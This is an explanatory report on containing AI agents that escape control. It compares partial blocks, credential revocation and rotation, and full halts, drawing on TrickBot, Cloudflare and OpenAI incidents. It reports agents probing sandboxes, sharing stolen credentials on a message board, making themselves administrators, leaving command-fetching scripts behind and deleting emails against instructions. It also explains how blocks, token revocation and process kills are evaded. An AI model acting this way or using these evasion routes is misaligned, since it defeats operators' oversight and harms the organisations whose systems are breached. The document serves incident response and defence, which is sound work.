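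Agents can find a way around a block faster than the simple model predicts. Those that can still exchange clues will search more efficiently than separate ones. The rate can also rise during a run. OpenAI found that the longer its agents could work on a task, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and eventually join the message board. A block may therefore hold for the first few hours and fail once the agents have run out of legitimate things to try. This suggests reducing the budget of each run as another partial measure.

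### The TrickBot takedown

Security teams have experience repeatedly closing routes while an opponent replaces them. One of the best-measured cases is the 2020 action against TrickBot, a botnet, or network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. The criminals used the botnet to spread ransomware, which locks up computers until the victim pays. The infected computers received their commands from control servers.

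The first strike on Trickbot came on 22 September. It was probably the work of the US military's Cyber Command, according to *Trickbot down, but is it out?* (2020) by Intel 471, a company that tracks cybercrime. Infected machines received altered settings meant to break their contact with the control servers. The criminals restored working settings within 24 hours. They needed longer after a second strike of the same kind, and lost some machines permanently. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm CrowdStrike saw only about 10,000 machines become unreachable.

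Microsoft announced its own action on 12 October, after a court order allowed it to have servers shut down. Only two days later, infected machines were again receiving commands to install TrickBot, according to Intel 471's *That was quick* (2020). But Microsoft and its partners kept going. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) gives the count as of 18 October:

| | Identified | Disabled |
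|---|---|---|
| Original servers | 69 | 62 |
| Replacements the criminals tried to add | 59 | 58 |
| Total | 128 | 120 (94%) |

The criminals had tried to replace almost as many servers as they had lost. Microsoft could keep up because it went back to court for further orders and had hosting companies ready to act. It identified a new server, found its host, settled the legal basis and had the server disabled in less than three hours. One host disabled a server less than six minutes after Microsoft notified it.

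The pressure worked for a while, and on 6 November Intel 471 could find no working TrickBot control servers. But by then the criminals had switched to another program, BazarLoader, and were continuing their ransomware attacks. They had also used other tools to keep access to valuable networks they had already entered, so losing the servers did not shut them out. A new version of TrickBot appeared on 9 November. Research by Recorded Future, described in The Record, indicated that the criminals were rebuilding on more resilient infrastructure.

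The TrickBot takedown had little lasting effect. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims in the 11 months after it. TrickBot was the most common malicious software in May, June and September 2021. They concluded that it is easier to take down a botnet than to keep it down.

Microsoft aimed only to disrupt TrickBot around the US election of 3 November, and it seems to have succeeded in that. It couldn't remove the cause, because the people behind TrickBot remained free. An operator of AI agents is in a much better position because it can shut down the agents themselves, but it may have less time between rounds than Microsoft had.

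The earlier model roughly predicts when repeated closing can work. If the team needs *d* hours to notice and close each substitute, and the agents need 1/(*nr*) hours to find the next, some route will be open for a fraction *d*/(*d* + 1/(*nr*)) of the time. For a thousand independent agents at *r* = 0.001, a three-hour response leaves a route open 75% of the time, and a six-minute response reduces this to 9%. With a single agent, even the three-hour response leaves a route open only 0.3% of the time. Because *r* should fall as the easiest substitutes disappear, these figures overstate how often a route will be open over a long incident, but the early rounds are still too fast for a team to manage by hand.

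### Automatic containment

Software can respond faster than people. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that checks for incidents after each step an agent takes and applies a remedy developers have prepared. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers the check, what counts as an incident, written in ordinary English, and the remedy. One rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code. If a copy of a sensitive file is in an unprotected folder, the agent has to delete it and make sure no other sensitive files are exposed. AIR then ends the task and has the agent write a new rule that blocks similar plans in later runs.

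Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three types of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. They took dangerous tasks from existing benchmarks and wrote rules for each category of danger. In a simulated household, 143 of 250 tasks led to an incident, and AIR detected all 143 and repaired 134. With an agent that used a web browser, 47 of 210 tasks led to an incident, and AIR detected 44 and repaired 43. On average, the checks took 7 to 12 seconds and the remedies 11 to 26 seconds, depending on the type of agent.

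AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35, so there was little successful browser work that AIR could have wrongly flagged. The checks made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

When the researchers removed the remedies prepared in advance and left the agent to devise its own repair, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the household and from 98% to 77% in the browser, and repairs took roughly 30% longer. The rules that AIR added after incidents also helped prevent new ones. Over three rounds of the same 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none.

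These results are better evidence about accidents than about agents that work around controls. The rounds repeated the same tasks, so the decline shows that AIR can stop a known mistake from recurring, but not that it would stop an agent from finding a substitute. The agent itself also judges whether an incident has occurred and carries out the repair. This is reasonable when the agent has made an honest mistake, but unsafe when it is trying to hide a shortcut. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning and suggest referring uncertain cases to people.

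Checking after each step is also too late to prevent some harm. Xiao and colleagues treated 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident as irreversible, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online. For these, AIR could only try to prevent a repeat.

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, proposed a framework with several levels of containment. Most of them worked at the bank Barclays, and their argument against stopping agents abruptly reflects this. If an operator ends a trading agent halfway through a series of trades, the bank may be left with a risky position that the remaining trades would have offset. MI9 therefore reserves termination for critical violations that its four milder levels fail to contain:

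- **Monitoring:** the agent continues, but staff collect more data and must approve high-risk decisions.
- **Planning intervention:** the agent may finish its current task but may not make new plans until someone has reviewed it.
- **Tool restriction:** the agent loses certain tools or receives safer versions, such as read-only access.
- **Execution isolation:** the agent moves to a controlled environment where its tools return realistic but simulated results, so staff can observe it without outside effects.

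The software chooses a level based on the violation and the agent's autonomy. If an agent has started other agents, a restriction may have to cover them too, or the first agent could delegate the forbidden action to them.

Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. It detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only about 58% of attempts before they were complete. Two combinations of existing tools blocked 12% and 2%. The gap between detecting and blocking matters in a live incident because a single completed attempt can give every agent a new route.

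The test also did not closely resemble a real incident. Language models wrote the scenarios and logs and scored the results, so no live agent could try to work around a restriction. Many of the scenarios involved attacks such as prompt injection, and only 42 involved reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in an unintended way. Wang and colleagues also designed the component that checks sequences of actions to miss an occasional violation rather than interrupt legitimate work. That may suit routine banking, but it is risky once an operator knows that agents are breaching their limits.

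### When partial measures are enough

Partial measures work best when the fault lies in one tool or one agent. If a customer-service agent issues wrong refunds because its refund tool misreads currencies, removing the tool eliminates the cause and stops the harm, while the agent keeps answering questions. The agent has no reason to look for a substitute, and a person can process refunds until the tool works again. Isolating one faulty agent can be just as effective if it has not passed its work or methods to others.

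Removing a channel, tool or permission also preserves services that people depend on, and responders have to weigh this against the disruption a halt would cause. A hospital that finds its scheduling agent sending unauthorised messages may prefer to block outgoing messages and let the agent keep managing appointments. This is safer with one agent than with a thousand, and when staff can reverse the harm.

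A partial measure is mainly useful for delaying agents that are actively looking for a way through, while the operator traces the agents involved, saves the logs and prepares a full halt. The operator should set a deadline when it applies the measure, based on how many agents are running. By the simple model, a block that would delay one agent for several weeks may delay a thousand agents for less than an hour.

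## Revoking and rotating credentials

Like closing a channel or removing a tool, withdrawing a credential leaves the agents running, but it can also work against agents the operator has not identified and copies of a key that have left the operator's systems. Revocation makes the credential invalid, while rotation replaces it with a new one so that legitimate software that depends on it can keep working.

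### What a credential allows after its agent has stopped

Many of the credentials that agents carry are keys and tokens that, as NIST points out, do not prove identity and can be used by any person or program that obtains them. A key that an agent has copied elsewhere therefore still works after the agent's process has stopped.

In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found that an agent running on GPT-5.6 used a production credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Shutting down the agent that had originally stolen the credential would not have prevented this. Closing the board would have stopped more agents from getting the credential there, but agents that had already copied it could still have used it.

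If responders stop an agent's process without revoking its credentials, the agent can restart with the same identity and permissions. AWS's guidance, *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, lists this as a common mistake. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, identifies the token as what lets an attacker keep access to cloud services, typically when it grants more access than the agent needs.

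### Four ways to withdraw access

Suppose an agent uses a company's document store through a service account, an account for software rather than a person. The agent sends the account's password to a login server. The server checks it and issues a token, a small file that states who the holder is and what they may do. The server signs the token with a secret signing key, and the document store accepts the token because the signature is genuine.

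The operator can intervene at four points in this arrangement:

| Act | What it ends | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the account | New logins with that account | Tokens the server has already issued |
| Revoking a token | That token, at services that check for revocation | The same token at services that don't check, and other tokens from the same login |
| Rotating a secret, such as the password | Logins with the old secret | Tokens that someone obtained earlier with the old secret |
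| Replacing the signing key | Every token signed with the old key, genuine or forged | Access at any service that still trusts the old key |

None of the four removes other accounts or keys that the agent has created. A confirmed password change stops the next login, but the agent may still be reading documents with the token it got from the last one.

### Why a revoked token may still work

A login server can keep a record of every session, and each service can check it on every request. In this "stateful" design, revocation takes effect at the next request. According to *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), large systems often avoid this approach because the central record can become a bottleneck and the design seldom works between organisations. NIST (2026) has since finalised this draft guidance.

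The "stateless" alternative puts everything the service needs into the token, including an expiry time. The login server signs the token with a private key, and the service verifies the signature with the matching public key, without contacting the login server. If the operator revokes the token at 14:30 and it expires at 15:30, a service that checks only the signature and the expiry time will accept it for another hour.

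To limit this delay, the login server can issue two tokens. The agent shows services an access token, which expires soon. The refresh token lasts longer, but the agent can use it only to get new access tokens from the login server, which can refuse. CISA's *Block and Reissue Tokens CM0080* advises responders to put the refresh token on a deny list, since they cannot invalidate a stateless access token on the server. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour. They also suggest two draft standards that would spread revocations faster, but warn that it may be technically impossible to cut off every access token derived from one stolen identity.

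Access can also outlast the token, because an application may open its own session when it accepts a token and keep that session open after the token expires. In *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, the security writer Wes (2026) therefore recommends measuring containment time from the revocation command until the last system refuses access.

Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* describes a recent exercise by CISA's red team, staff who attack an organisation with its consent to test its defences. One of the two organisations isolated three compromised workstations in 10, two and 20 minutes. But neither had mature procedures for revoking tokens, so the red team could still reach cloud services after losing access elsewhere. In one case, according to the article, the team had used a stolen refresh token to create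 a new credential for an application, and that credential survived a response aimed at the user's account.

### The exposure window

The time during which an agent can misuse a token is the sum of three parts:

exposure window = detection delay + revocation delay + remaining token life

Suppose an agent begins to misuse its access at 14:00. The operator notices at 14:20 and takes another 10 minutes to revoke the refresh token. If the agent renewed its one-hour access token just before 14:30, that token works until 15:30. The window for misuse is therefore 20 + 10 + 60 = 90 minutes.

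The token's remaining life could be shorter. If the agent had last renewed at 14:10, the token would expire at 15:10 and the window would be 70 minutes. With one agent that renews only when its token expires, the average remaining life is 30 minutes. But if a thousand agents renew at random times, the last token to expire will have 59.9 minutes left on average. An operator with many agents should plan for the full hour.

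Cutting the token life to five minutes would reduce the window in the example to 35 minutes, but tokens would need renewing twelve times as often. Having services check every request centrally would reduce it to 30 minutes. Only faster detection and response could shorten it further. If revoking a token took as long as OpenAI's first stop on 19 July, more than five and a half hours, the final hour before the token expired would be less than a sixth of the total window.

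SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, estimates that AI attackers extend their privileges and spread through networks about 47 times as fast as humans. The estimate is rough and combines several studies, but at that speed an AI attacker would do about 70 hours of a human intruder's work in the example's 90-minute window.

### When the signing key is stolen

Someone with the signing key can make new tokens, without stealing any, in any name and with any expiry time, and their signatures will pass a service's check. Revoking individual tokens accomplishes nothing, because the holder of the key can make more. The last term of the formula therefore has no upper limit, and the window stays open until services stop trusting the key.

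*NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack in which foreign intruders used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Galluzzo told Fierce Network, for *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with.

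If nobody notices the theft, the thief keeps access until the operator next replaces the key on schedule. The NIST draft recommends using a signing key for at most 30 days if a cloud provider shares it among many customers, three months if it serves a single customer, and a year if it is on an organisation's own premises. A thief who copies the key just after a replacement could use it for roughly the full period.

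A scheduled replacement normally includes a period when services accept both the old and the new key, so that nobody's work stops. In an incident this overlap would preserve the thief's access, so the operator has to omit it and make everyone log in again. Three steps complete the emergency replacement:

1. Create the new key in a place the agents cannot reach, preferably in a hardware module that can sign tokens without releasing the key.
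2. Remove the old public key from the list that services consult, and make services with a stored copy of the list reload it.
3. Destroy every copy of the old private key, including backups, and confirm that each service rejects a token signed with it.

A leftover copy of an old key can restore access until every service rejects that key, as it did for OpenAI's agents on 19 July.

### The Kerberos double reset

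Security teams have long had a procedure for the theft of such a root secret. Most company Windows networks use Kerberos as their login system. Servers called domain controllers issue its tokens, or tickets, and protect them with a key derived from the password of a single account, krbtgt. An intruder who obtains that key can forge a ticket for any user. In a test that CISA described in an earlier advisory, its red team compromised a domain controller and then used forged credentials to move between computers at several sites.

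The established remedy for a stolen krbtgt key is to reset the krbtgt password twice. Domain controllers keep the current and previous passwords so that a change does not invalidate every ticket in use. After one reset, the stolen key belongs to the previous password, so forged tickets still work. The second reset removes the stolen key.

In routine maintenance, administrators wait at least the maximum ticket lifetime, ten hours by default, between the two resets and check that the first change has reached every domain controller. During an attack, they may shorten the wait and accept that legitimate users and services will have to log in again. Both resets are useless if the intruder still controls a domain controller, because the intruder can copy the new key from it.

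Responders revoking an agent's credentials need to know how many old keys the system continues to accept. If it still accepts the previous key, replacing the key once does not yet lock anyone out.

### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

Even an organisation with a capable security team can overlook part of a rotation. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, uses the company Okta to manage its staff's logins. On 18 October 2023, an intruder in Okta's systems obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to rotate all of them. According to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, it missed four out of thousands:

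| Missed credential | What it opened |
|---|---|
| A token for the service Moveworks | Remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software, which held its internal wiki and bug reports |
| A service account for the application Smartsheet | Administrator access to the bug reports |
| A service account for Bitbucket | The source code |
| An account for an Amazon cloud environment | An isolated system with no customer data |

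Cloudflare had skipped these four credentials because its staff mistakenly believed they were unused. That belief was a reason to revoke them immediately, because revoking an unused credential breaks nothing. If something does break, the operator learns that the credential was in use.

The intruder began probing on 14 November, 27 days after the Okta breach. Cloudflare's systems refused attempts to log in to Okta and the company's customer dashboard. On 15 November, the intruder entered the Atlassian software with the Moveworks token and the Smartsheet account. Over the following days, they searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and viewed bug-tracker entries about rotating secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

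On 16 November the intruder created a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet account. On 22 November they installed a remote-control program on the Atlassian server. They then viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them to that server. Cloudflare could not determine whether the copies had left its network and assumed they had.

An automated alert reached the security team at 16:00 on 23 November. The team disabled the stolen Smartsheet account at 16:35, found and disabled the fake employee account 48 minutes later, and blocked the intruder's known internet addresses at 21:31. But the remote-control program was still running. The last sign of the intruder came at 10:44 the next morning, more than 18 hours after the team had disabled the Smartsheet account. The team removed the program at 11:59.

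Cloudflare then rotated every production credential, more than 5,000 in all, a larger rotation than the one it had intended to do in October. It also examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder and reinstalled every machine in its global network. This work was the company's highest priority for over a month, and the immediate effort ended on 5 January. CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. No customer data was affected, which Prince and colleagues credit to controls that kept the intruder from moving beyond the Atlassian systems.

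Cloudflare attributes the attack to a government, so the intruder was probably patient and skilled. An agent might need less patience and skill, because it can try thousands of old keys and needs only one that still works.

### The order of work

In a routine rotation, staff create a new secret, deliver it to the software that needs it, and retire the old one when everything has switched over. If agents are misusing the old secret, this order gives them extra time and may give them the new secret as well. Responders should revoke the old secret first, accept that legitimate services will stop for a while, and issue replacements once they know the agents cannot read them.

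Whether rotation works depends mostly on where the new secrets go. If OpenAI's responders had put replacements in the store that agents were reading on 19 July, the agents could have read those too. Responders should therefore start with the credentials that unlock other credentials, such as those for the secret store and the login server. They would also be wise to plan the work somewhere the agents can't access, since the intruder at Cloudflare was reading about the company's earlier response.

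AWS recommends preparing an automated sequence for cutting off a single agent. Software records the agent's memory and open sessions, then attaches a rule to the agent's role that denies every request, and finally warns other systems that depend on the agent. The rule blocks even unexpired tokens because AWS checks a role's permissions at each request. Recording the memory first preserves evidence but delays revocation, so it should take seconds.

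Responders next need to find everything that the agents derived from the original credential. The agents that made themselves administrators of OpenAI's package server on 26 June started from the ordinary shared credential, and revoking it would have left the accounts they created in place. Responders can trace this access by listing every account, key and permission that the compromised identity has created since its first known misuse, then doing the same for each item on the list.

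Some of the credentials an agent uses will belong to other people. According to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, OpenAI's agents used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services. They used one account as a relay and another for storage. OpenAI could not revoke these credentials itself, only alert the account holders or the services.

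Alerting the owner may not be enough. *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites a finding by the security company GitGuardian that 64% of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, but the persistence of old keys fits what OpenAI's agents found. Until the owner acts, the operator can at least block its agents from reaching the service.

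For a large organisation, the slowest step may be finding out which software uses which secret. In July 2026, agents attacked a company whose response included rotating every credential and rebuilding a third of its environment. SANS drew up a checklist from the company's debrief. It covers how long a complete rotation would take and when the organisation last did one for real. An organisation that hasn't rehearsed a rotation can only guess the revocation delay in the formula.

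### One credential for many agents

If a thousand agents share a credential, as OpenAI's research agents did, the server's log records all their requests under one name. The operator can see that an agent created an unauthorised account, but has to search the agents' transcripts or network records to find out which one. Revoking the credential would cut off all thousand agents, so the operator has reason to hesitate if the evidence is still weak and the other 999 have done nothing wrong.

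If each run had its own credential that expired when the run ended, the operator could revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. The operator would then lose only one agent's work to a false alarm.

Separate credentials don't guarantee attribution, because an agent can post its credential for others to use, and the log would then attribute their actions to the wrong agent. Sender-constrained tokens reduce this risk because each is tied to a second secret that stays on the agent's machine, so a copy doesn't work elsewhere. *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0*, an article from the identity specialists' association IDPro, counts them among the most secure practices but acknowledges that organisations may not be ready for them. It suggests short-lived tokens with narrow permissions as an easier step. An agent with a sender-constrained token can still use it to carry out requests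 on behalf of other agents.

### When agents can obtain new credentials

Rotating a stolen credential can end an incident by itself if that credential was the only way in and nothing that holds it can reach the replacement. This applies when an operator has ended an agent's run and then finds the agent's key in a public file, or when a company's attackers are outside its network and have left nothing behind in it.

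Rotating a secret may not cut off an agent running inside the operator's own systems, because the agent may receive the new secret automatically. Many systems deliver rotated secrets to every authorised program, and the misbehaving agent is usually still authorised. The program that launches agents may also give each one a fresh credential when it starts.

Frequent rotation helps little if the agent can obtain each new secret. If the operator rotates a secret every *T* hours and the agent needs *a* hours to obtain the new one, the agent has access for a fraction 1 − *a*/*T* of the time. An agent that needs an hour has access 96% of the time with daily rotation. Rotating every two hours reduces this to 50%, but legitimate software then has to handle twelve changes a day. If the agent receives new secrets automatically, *a* is close to zero and no rotation schedule will help.

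Agents can also switch to credentials that the operator never issued. OpenAI found that this began well before the July attack. An agent in training used a publicly exposed Hugging Face token on 13 May, and others found six such tokens on 26 May. OpenAI could not have invalidated any of these tokens by rotating its own credentials. To keep such agents out, the operator has to block every way they could get new credentials or stop the agents.

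## Stopping all the agents

Stopping all the agents, instead of blocking one of their abilities, spares the operator from having to guess which workaround they will find next. This is easiest with one agent on one computer, but even then the obvious way to stop the agent can fail.

### An email agent that kept deleting

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, lost control of an agent she was using to sort her email. The agent ran in a program called OpenClaw on a Mac mini. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but after she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

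Yue said the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during a long run the surrounding software replaces older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out a restriction, the restriction no longer affects what the model does. A large inbox reaches that limit sooner than a small one, which may be why the problem didn't appear in the test.

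Willison describes a screenshot of the agent running commands to bulk-delete emails while Yue repeatedly tries to stop it by message. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, and she had to run to the computer. She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

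These accounts all rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots. They differ on the damage, since the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete emails, but they agree that her messages did not stop the agent. This is because a chat message is just more text for the model, while ending the process works whatever the model outputs. Yue might have stopped the deletions sooner by revoking the agent's mailbox access from her phone, because that request would have gone to the email provider rather than the agent.

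### The parts of a full halt

Yue had one computer to deal with, and apparently nothing on it restarted the agent. In a larger deployment, agents run on many machines and other software keeps starting them. A full halt then has six parts:

| Part | What continues without it |
|---|---|
| Refuse new launches | The launching program replaces the agents that have ended |
| Cancel queued and scheduled work | Tasks start when their turn comes, perhaps days later |
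| Disable automatic restart | Interrupted tasks resume on other machines |
| End running processes | The current agents keep working |
| Reach sub-agents and other programs the agents started | Delegated work goes on without the agent that delegated it |
| Account for actions already sent to other services | Payments, messages and remote jobs still take effect |

The operator should refuse launches, clear the queue and disable restarts before ending any processes. Suppose 1,000 agents are running, a script ends ten per second, and other software restarts each one after a minute. The script ends the last agent after 100 seconds, and a minute later all 1,000 are running again. Even if the script keeps repeating, 400 agents will be running at any moment, because only the 600 it ended in the past minute are down.

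The programs that agents start may contain no model. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents installed a script that fetched a file of commands every five seconds and ran any new ones. If OpenAI had ended every agent at that point, the script would have kept fetching the file, and anyone able to change the file could have used the script to run their own commands.

Other actions take effect later, on machines the agents don't run on. On 9 July, agents replaced a trusted software image in the package server's cache with one they had altered. Any OpenAI system that later requested the trusted image could have run the altered one, even after every agent had been stopped. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. To find such effects, responders have to go through what the agents sent or changed and check each item at its destination.

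### How a killed process comes back

Large computing systems distribute work through a job system, which is designed so that one broken machine doesn't waste hours of computation. This makes killing a process an unreliable way to stop an agent:

1. The job system assigns a task to an agent on machine A. Every ten minutes it saves the agent's files and working text to shared storage.
2. A responder notices the agent misbehaving and kills its process.
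3. Machine A stops sending the regular signal that shows the task is running. A crash would have the same effect.
4. After a minute without a signal, the job system returns the task to the queue.
5. Machine B picks up the task, loads the last saved state and continues.

If the responder checks only machine A, the stop appears to have worked. On machine B, the agent has lost at most ten minutes of work, and its saved text still includes any workaround it found before the last save. Restarting the task from the beginning would at least discard that text.

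The responder should cancel the task in the job system before killing the process. The saved state is useful evidence, but it should be kept in storage that the job system cannot load from. Otherwise, a colleague who doesn't know about the incident may resume the task as a matter of routine.

### Immediate and controlled stops

Machine designers also have to choose between stopping at once and stopping in an orderly way. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They have rough equivalents for agents:

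| Category | Machine | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power to the moving parts immediately | Kill the processes at once |
| 1 | Use power to bring the machine to a stop, then cut it | Block new actions, settle unfinished ones, then end the processes |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a stop and leave the power on | Pause the agents and keep their processes in memory |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power cut, because a machine that still has power could move again. Pausing agents likewise is not a full halt, because their working state and perhaps their open connections remain, and a single command could restart them.

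Shutting everything down is not always the quickest way to stop agents' actions from taking effect. A payment that an agent has already sent may go through after its process ends, unless a system that is still running cancels it.

Unlike a motor, which uses its remaining power only to brake, an agent given time to finish its work may use that time for something else. If 1,000 agents each act once every ten seconds, a 30-second grace period allows 3,000 more actions. In a control incident, the operator should therefore block the agents' actions from the first second and leave the orderly shutdown to ordinary software with fixed rules. If no such software exists, an immediate stop is usually safer. An exception is an agent that controls physical equipment, because stopping it halfway through a task may be dangerous.

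The machinery standard also says that resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow someone to start it with a separate command. Operators of agents should copy this rule, because if they only suspend the queue during a halt, lifting the suspension releases all the old tasks at once.

### A payment interrupted halfway

Suppose an agent is transferring $10,000 between accounts at two banks. Account A holds $50,000 and account B holds $20,000. The agent first asks A's bank to debit the money, then asks B's bank to credit it. What a responder has to do depends on when the halt occurs:

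| Moment of the halt | Account A | Account B | What the responder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debit | $50,000 | $20,000 | Nothing |
| After the debit, before the agent requests the credit | $40,000 | $20,000 | Completes the transfer or refunds A |
| After the agent requests the credit, before a reply | $40,000 | $20,000 or $30,000 | Asks B's bank whether it credited the money |
| After both banks confirm | $40,000 | $30,000 | Nothing, if the payment was legitimate |

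The missing reply causes the most trouble because the credit request may never have arrived, or it may have succeeded and only the confirmation was lost. If the responder repeats a credit that already succeeded, B ends up with $40,000. If the responder refunds A after the credit succeeded, the accounts hold $80,000 between them, which is $10,000 too much.

Giving every payment a unique number in advance removes much of this risk. A service that supports these numbers will carry out a request only once, even if it arrives several times, so the responder can safely send the credit again. The number also helps if a job system resumes the agent from a state saved before the debit. Without it, the agent might debit A a second time, leaving $30,000. The saved state has to include the number, or the resumed agent will create a new one.

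If an agent is transferring money between two accounts in the same database, the software can treat the debit and credit as a single transaction, so that halting the agent between them cancels the debit. This is rarely possible when the accounts are at different banks, so the operator needs a prepared way to reverse each step.

During a control incident, the responder must also check whether anyone authorised the payment. Software that automatically completes interrupted transfers would complete an unauthorised one too. It is safer for the software to record the payment's state and hold it until a person decides whether to finish or reverse it.

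### Where to put the kill switch

A kill switch is reliable only if the agents cannot change it. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents became administrators of the cluster, which gave them control over the software that starts and stops work on its machines. They also obtained access tokens for the service that manages identities in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI does not report that the agents interfered with the shutdown, but they might have been able to alter either system, so a stop command that depended on one of them would not have been reliable.

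The switch that stops all the agents needs its own account and credentials, on infrastructure the agents could not reach even if they took over the machine they run on. OpenAI is applying this principle to its network, with controls meant to prevent a compromised service from changing its own boundaries.

An operator can enforce a halt at the server that runs the model and on the machines where the agents' processes run. An agent needs a new output from the model for each further step, so if the server refuses requests, all the agents that depend on it stop at their next step, wherever their scaffolds are running. Scripts they have already started will continue, so the operator also has to end those processes directly.

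Neither method works on a copy of the model on someone else's hardware. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to pay particular attention to any way agents could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring. Operators have to block these before an incident, because a kill switch cannot retrieve a copy afterwards.

The switch should also stop agents that it cannot reach. An agent cut off by a broken network link never receives a stop signal, so it keeps working. The alternative is to send every action through a gateway that requires a current permit, which a control service renews each minute. Each gateway then refuses further actions within a minute if the operator stops the renewals to halt the agents, or if a broken link keeps the renewals from arriving.

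With this design, the agents also stop whenever the control service fails. If the service is unavailable 0.1% of the time, the agents lose almost nine hours a year. Permits that last ten minutes would keep the agents running through short failures, but would also let them act for up to ten minutes after the operator orders a halt. For agents that can move money or attack other systems, the shorter permit is worth the interruptions.

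### Choosing the scope and checking that the halt is complete

An operator can stop a single run, every agent of one type, every agent running on one model, or everything. Stopping one run is enough if the fault is confined to it and the agent has shared nothing. If the fault is in the tools or instructions common to one type of agent, the operator has to stop every agent of that type. If the fault is a tendency the model learned in training, the operator has to stop every agent running on that model. If the operator does not know which of these cases applies, it makes sense to stop everything.

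The OpenAI incident crossed all of these boundaries. Stopping only ExploitGym would have missed the training runs where the message board began, and stopping only the persistent model would have missed the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. NSA notes that control incidents can occur at any stage of development, testing or deployment, so a switch that covers only finished products is too narrow.

Whatever the scope, the operator needs an inventory to know whether the halt is complete. After staff reported that the persistent model's family was shut down, OpenAI still had to find one more checkpoint. If the inventory lists 500 runs and responders end all 500, an unlisted run could still be active.

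A better check is to compare records from separate sources, such as the job system's task list, the processes on each machine, the requests reaching the model servers and the cloud provider's bill. Anything that appears in only one of them needs an explanation. Responders should also check that activity has fallen to zero. OpenAI's missed checkpoint handled little traffic, and a 99% fall could easily look like a complete stop on a graph of total requests.

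The inventory should include the agents' identities as well as their processes. Saul (2026), who manages the team at AWS that responds to customers' security incidents, recommends cataloguing every role, key and service account an AI system uses, along with the tokens that let one service act for another. The catalogue has to be made before an incident, because responders can't search for accounts they don't know exist, and agents may be creating new ones during the response.

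### The US guidance and OpenAI's halting tools

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers halting agents in practice 6, "Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity". Halting depends on preparations that the agencies list under practice 1. Operators should write a policy that sets out the intended response to defined scenarios, and build infrastructure to enforce it automatically. They should also build mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate agents after an incident or a near-miss, such as a failed escape attempt.

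Johnson reports that the agencies want companies to adopt "shut down policies" on when to take a model or test offline. They also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. Requiring an executive to approve every stop could slow a response. Companies could better meet both aims if executives approve the policy in advance and decide on restarts, while on-call staff and software can stop agents without their approval.

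OpenAI staff who receive the company's most severe alerts can end the experiments involved, and the company is working on infrastructure that would end an evaluation automatically if staff do not respond quickly. It also plans to specify who may pause or terminate activity, isolate systems and approve their return.

OpenAI is developing tools that find and stop evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. On 19 July, such a tool could have stopped every ExploitGym run together, but only after responders had identified the source themselves. A broader stop, such as halting all cyber evaluations, would have required less diagnosis.

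OpenAI describes the planned tools as a way to halt evaluations, but its agents built the first message board during training. For training runs, the company's plan instead sets severity thresholds that determine whether to contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or wait until the next run. Responders would still need a way to contain the most urgent problems in training as quickly as they could stop an evaluation.

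### The costs of halting and of waiting

The work lost in a halt depends mainly on how often the system saves its state. If it saves every ten minutes, each agent loses five minutes of work on average, so stopping 1,000 agents loses about 83 hours of agent time. This loss is usually minor because the operator can run the tasks again. If the system saves nothing, each agent loses all the work from its run. Frequent saving makes operators less reluctant to halt, provided they have disabled automatic restart.

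A halt can be much more disruptive when customers or other software depend on the agents. Saul advises operators to work out in advance which parts they can isolate without breaking the service, and how much harm doing nothing would cause. A company whose agents handle refunds, for example, might arrange for staff to process urgent ones by hand. It should test this arrangement on a quiet day, because staff who have not handled refunds for a year may no longer have the access or knowledge they need.

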